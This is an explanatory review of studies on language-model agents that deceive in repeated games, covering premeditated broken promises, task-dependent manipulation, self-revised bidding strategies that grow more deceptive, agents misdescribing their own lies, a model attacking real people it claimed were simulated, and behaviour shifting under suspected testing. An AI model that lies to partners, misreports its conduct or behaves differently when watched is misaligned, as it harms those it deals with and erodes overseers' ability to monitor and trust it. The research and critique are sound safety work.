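The same agent is slightly helpful, slightly harmful or very harmful, depending on what it is compared with. Never investing is the right comparison for deciding whether someone should play at all. A typical human trustee is more relevant for a company that wants to replace a person with the agent. Comparison with a fully trusting relationship with an honest partner shows how much more an investor could have gained, but few real partners would meet that standard.

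These totals also assume how much the investor would send to each partner, but people adjust their investments to the partner they have. A tester should therefore measure the alternatives with real participants. The tester also has to label every partner the same way, since people who know they are playing with a machine may cooperate less whatever it does.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the agent's timing. To measure that effect, the tester could use a trustee that makes the same repayments as the agent but in a random order. If investors do worse with the agent than with this trustee, the order of the agent's repayments caused the difference. The deception bonus that Ahmadi and colleagues define cannot replace this comparison, because it measures how much more the agent gains than it would with an openly announced strategy, not what its partner loses.

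## Comparing what an agent plans, says and does

The dispute over Cicero's promise to England was about what Cicero was planning when it made the promise. Agents built on language models can write down their plans, so researchers can compare an agent's plan with what it tells others and what it then does. This is more direct than changing the game and inferring a motive from how the agent responds, but only if the written plan reflects what drives the agent's actions.

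### Three records of each choice

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan covering the action it intended, what it would announce and how it would react to the others. The agents then announced their actions in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements. Making an announcement had no direct effect on payoffs. Finally, each agent privately chose an action, which did not have to match its announcement.

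After each round, the agents saw everyone's choices and payoffs and gave one another trust scores from 1 (will definitely defect or lie) to 5 (reliable). They saw their own scores again when planning the next round. The prompts included an instruction to maximise the agent's own outcome, but not the number of rounds it would play.

The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick and played six games in groups of five. In 18 conditions, all five agents ran on the same model, and in the other 108, one or two ran on a different model from the rest. Each of the 126 conditions ran 20 times, which gives about 126,000 turns. Nobody trained the models on these games, so any change over the ten rounds came from what the agents had read about earlier rounds.

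An agent breaks a commitment when its action differs from its announcement. The premeditation rate is the share of broken commitments in which the plan already differed from the announcement:

premeditation rate = (turns where action ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan) / (turns where action ≠ announcement).

If agents break 50 of 200 announcements, and the plan already differed from the announcement in 40 of those 50 cases, the premeditation rate is 80 per cent. In the other 10 cases, the agent announced what it planned and then did something else, which Shi and colleagues call impulsive deviation.

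The formula works best with only two possible actions, because if an agent's plan and action both differ from its announcement, the agent must have done what it planned. In the three games with six possible actions, an agent might plan to contribute nothing, announce 5 tokens and contribute 2. The formula counts this as premeditated, although the written definition excludes it.

### How often agents broke their word

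The table covers groups that used a single model. Each cell gives the percentage of commitments broken, followed by the premeditation rate in brackets.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma:** order a cheap or expensive dish and split the bill | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
| **El Farol Bar:** go out or stay at home; going pays only if at most two go | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
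| **Tragedy of the Commons:** catch 0–5 fish; everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.1 (28) |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma:** volunteer or not; everyone loses 5 if nobody does | 29.2 (4.5) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| **Public Goods:** give 0–5 tokens to a shared pool | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
| **Weakest Link:** choose an effort of 0–5; the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3 (76) | 0 (none broken) | 25.0 (75) |

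No model was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of its commitments in one game and 15.3 per cent in another, while Claude broke between 0 and 61.9 per cent, depending on the game. Claude kept all its commitments in the Weakest Link, where an agent loses very little by being honest. An agent that expects the others to choose an effort of 5 earns the most by also choosing 5, and it benefits if they know that it will.

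Shi and colleagues emphasise that agents had usually planned to break their commitments. This holds in 13 of the 17 conditions where agents broke any. In the other four, most of the broken commitments were impulsive. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, for example, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 per cent of its broken commitments. An agent in that game might announce that it will volunteer, hear a later speaker make the same offer, and leave the job to that speaker.

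### When a false announcement is not exploitation

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who orders it and costs 8. The cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. If all five order the cheap dish, each gets 5 − 2 = 3, and if all order the expensive one, each gets 10 − 8 = 2. A diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gets 5 more in enjoyment and pays 1.20 of the 6 added to the bill, a net gain of 3.80. Each of the others loses 1.20.

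GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke nearly all their commitments in this game and had planned to do so in nearly every case, but no agent gained at another's expense. The GPT-5.2 agents promised to order the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 on average, almost the full reward for cooperating.

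The Llama agents' announcements were false, but they do not clearly meet the working definition of deception, because it is hard to see how an agent benefited from the false belief it caused. Ordering the cheap dish was generous whatever the others expected. The agents gave each other an average trust score of 1.07, close to the minimum, even though they were cooperating almost perfectly.

False announcements can also waste an opportunity without benefiting anyone. In the El Farol Bar game, Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed home, which pays 0. Their payoffs imply that an agent went only once in 1,000 turns. Two agents could have gone in every round and earned 10 each.

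A high premeditation rate therefore shows that agents' announcements differed from their plans, but payoffs are needed to tell who gained.

### What ten rounds taught them

Some agents became much more honest as the game continued, but this did not always make them more cooperative. These are four of the single-model conditions.

| Agents and game | Commitments broken, first and last round | Average payoff, first and last round |
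|---|---|---|
| Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100%, 21% | 2.00, 2.00 |
| GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 97%, 5% | 5.12, 5.03 |
| Claude, Public Goods | 100%, 8% | 5.00, 6.07 |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10%, 33% | −0.12, −1.53 |

In the Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents all promised to order the cheap dish in the first round and all ordered the expensive one. In later rounds they kept ordering it but began to say so. In Public Goods, each agent starts with 5 tokens, and the pool is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally, so agents average 5 tokens if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everyone contributes everything. The GPT-5.2 agents ended up contributing almost nothing and mostly admitted it. Only the Claude agents in Public Goods became both more honest and more cooperative, going from contributing nothing in the first round to about 2.1 tokens each in the last.

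The Volunteer's Dilemma was the only game in which an agent clearly began to break its commitments more often. A volunteer gets 0, and the others get 1 as long as somebody volunteers. Shi and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 learned to free-ride once it saw that others were willing to volunteer. This fits the fall in average payoff from −0.54 in the first five rounds to −0.91 in the last five. The average payoff over all ten rounds implies that there was no volunteer 15 to 26 per cent of the time. But the rate of broken commitments is not enough to show free-riding, because it also includes cases where an agent said it would not volunteer and then did.

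### Mixing models

Llama agents did well in the Diner's Dilemma when they played with each other, but in mixed groups they usually earned less than the other agents. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 when it announced first, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. In both cases the gap was wider when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

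Shi and colleagues think Llama treated announcements as commitments, while the other models treated them as cheap talk. This may explain its losses to GPT-5.2, which broke 79 per cent of its commitments in those groups. The explanation is less convincing for Claude, which broke only 14 per cent. The Claude agents mostly told Llama truthfully that they would order the expensive dish, and the payoffs imply that Llama still ordered the cheap one about half the time, so they profited mostly without deceiving it. Llama's disadvantage also reversed in one arrangement, where two Llama agents playing with three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents did.

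### Manipulation in different tasks

If honesty varies this much between games, a model's score in one test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) examined this with six models in 13,590 scenarios. They define manipulation as influencing someone by distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine an informed decision, and they make no claim about intention.

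The experiments varied the instructions (from forbidding manipulation to allowing it), the incentive, and how much the model needed manipulation to succeed (called "difficulty"). The table gives the main measure for each task and what affected it most.

| Task | Main measure | Largest influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over 100 tokens | Overstating a private valuation by more than 10% | Incentive |
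| Debate | Moving jurors' beliefs at least 10 points out of 100 towards the false side | Difficulty |
| Village Commons | Share of tokens kept back from a common pool | Instructions |
| Sales | Misleading or false answers to a buyer's questions | Difficulty |
| Committee | Bias towards a favoured candidate in private ratings | Difficulty |
| Inbox triage | Keeping messages on an unwelcome topic from the user | Instructions |

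Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of the first five tasks when the instructions allowed it, then compared the rankings for every pair of tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.055, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The model that manipulated most in the debates manipulated least in sales. With only six models, chance alone would typically move a single correlation by about 0.45, so the average of the ten pairs is better evidence than any one of them.

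The researchers also found that instructions or incentives mattered most when agents misrepresented what they would do, and difficulty mattered most when they misrepresented facts. They developed this distinction on the first five tasks, then correctly predicted the result for inbox triage before running that task. The distinction is still tentative, because a statistical test that allowed for the small number of tasks gave a p-value of 0.106, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The classification is also debatable, because they put bargaining in the first group even though an agent that overstates its valuation is misrepresenting a fact.

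Two of the measures do not require anyone to be misled. Village Commons is the only repeated game of the six. Six agents receive 20 tokens in each of eight rounds and can pledge contributions, send private messages and accuse free-riders. The main measure is the share of tokens an agent keeps, so an agent that openly refuses to contribute scores the same as one that pledges 20 tokens and gives none. In the committee task, the researchers measured the agent's private ratings before it tried to influence anyone. Recording plans and pledges separately, as Shi and colleagues did, would distinguish open defection from a false promise.

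The bargaining task gives clearer evidence about incentives. Agents split the tokens in proportion to the valuations they stated, so overstating a valuation brought a larger share. When the penalty for overstating was large enough to make it unprofitable, five models almost stopped doing it, but Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. In the other tasks, prompts that only restated an agent's goal or told it how its performance would be judged had much less effect.

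### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also change its strategy between games by revising its own instructions. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated bidding for contracts. Two agents, each with a private profile of its abilities, costs and limits, made offers to a client that saw only what they said. GPT-4o played the client and also checked the agents' claims against their profiles, so these results, like the honesty scores for trained negotiators, depend on a model's judgement.

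After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions. In the neutral version, the researchers gave no guidance about honesty. The table shows average results for six models whose original instructions did not mention deception.

| | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns containing deception | 48% | 63% |

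Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", one that rival strategies cannot displace once it is common. The experiment does not support a conclusion that strong, because the agents rewrote their instructions only once and no population of strategies competed over generations. Deception was also common from the start. The rewrite made it more frequent, but wins rose far more sharply, so the agents may also have learned to write better offers.

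The comparison with honesty is also unclear. Gemini won every bid after the researchers guided its rewrite towards honesty, but the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from this version, compared with about 3.7 under neutral guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as "rhetorical intensity", although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. Because guiding the agent towards honesty did not necessarily make it honest, the experiment cannot show how a truthful bidder would have done.

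The experiment suggests that an agent revising its own strategy to win has little reason to remove deception when its lies go undiscovered. The client never learned whether the winner could do the work. Different revisions could succeed in a repeated market where clients remembered failed contracts.

### Can researchers trust a written plan?

An agent's written plan is itself an output and may not describe the process that produces its action. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure *self-reported* premeditation. Their procedure may also have strengthened the link between plan and action. The prompts asked separately for an intended action and an announcement, which made it easy for agents to express a difference between the two. Agents then saw their plan again before announcing and before acting, so a model that tends to stay consistent with earlier text would often carry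 out the plan.

Even so, the plans sometimes predicted actions poorly. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's final choice matched its plan only 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance, though some of the changes may have been sensible responses to the announcements. In the Diner's Dilemma, its choices matched its plans almost every time. Researchers can test whether a plan influences the action by replacing it with a different one before the final choice. If the agent follows the substitute, the written plan at least partly drives its behaviour. If its choice doesn't change, the plan only described what the agent would do, perhaps inaccurately.

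Agents can also describe their past behaviour inaccurately. Ying and colleagues asked their bidding agents whether they had been deceptive. With neutral or honesty-guided rewrites, the agents acknowledged all the deception the auditor had found. After rewrites that encouraged deception, Gemini acknowledged only 67 per cent and Qwen 70 per cent, sometimes describing false claims as strategically necessary.

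A more serious mismatch occurred during a security test in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for that belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Although this was not a repeated game, it shows that neither a model's reasoning nor its answer to a direct question reliably predicts what it will do.

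These problems matter outside experiments because developers increasingly use one language model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### When a model suspects a test

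A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that believes its actions have real consequences. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how Anthropic checked whether its model Claude Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested.

In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored whether the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures do not measure whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

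In a repeated game, a model that suspects an honesty test might keep promises it would otherwise break, while one that thinks it is only playing a game might lie more freely, as people do in Diplomacy. The agents in *When Agents Lie* were told they were in "a strategic game", and Zaman and colleagues did not measure whether their models suspected a test. Researchers could compare how models behave under the same payoffs in an obvious game and in a realistic work task, and check in both whether the models' reasoning mentions a test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

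### Repeated games with people

All the partners in these experiments were programs, so the results do not show whether people would believe the agents' announcements. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people each played three 50-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters described the opponent as a human in one game, a rule-based program in another and a language model in the third. The opponent was always GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to maximise its own score and received the participant's choice after each round.

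People cooperated in 54.0 per cent of rounds with the supposed human, 47.5 per cent with the supposed rule-based program and 47.7 per cent with the acknowledged language model. The difference came mainly from the men, who cooperated in 58 per cent of rounds with the supposed human and 42 per cent with the supposed rule-based program. The study included only 15 men and 15 women, all aged between 18 and 29, so this pattern may not hold more widely.

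Participants also took longest to decide when they thought the opponent was human. Afterwards, 26 of the 30 said they had punished or rewarded the language model more than the rule-based program, although the same model played as both. Their beliefs about the opponent influenced how they treated it, as in the earlier experiments on disclosure.

The study by Jiang and colleagues provides very little evidence about manipulation. They measured how participants responded to a label, and the false labels came from the experimenters, not from GPT-4 Turbo. The players could not exchange messages, so the model had no opportunity to make a false promise. The rate of cooperation, whether high or low, would not show whether the model had manipulated anyone.

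Other experiments with people have allowed messages. Anwar and Georgalos found that a single exchange of messages increased cooperation with a chatbot in a repeated game, but the increase alone does not show whether the chatbot misled anyone. Wang, Song and colleagues recorded broken promises, but their participants met a new partner every round, so no agent could build up one person's trust and then exploit it.

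Combining these designs would give a more direct test. A person could play many rounds with the same agent. Before each round, the agent would write a private plan and announce its move, and the person would state what they expected it to do before choosing their own move. For half the participants, the software would force the agent to do what it had announced. If people playing an unrestricted agent mispredicted its moves more often and earned less than the other half, while the agent earned more, its freedom to break promises would have helped it and harmed them. The private plans would help show which promises the agent had intended to break when it made them.
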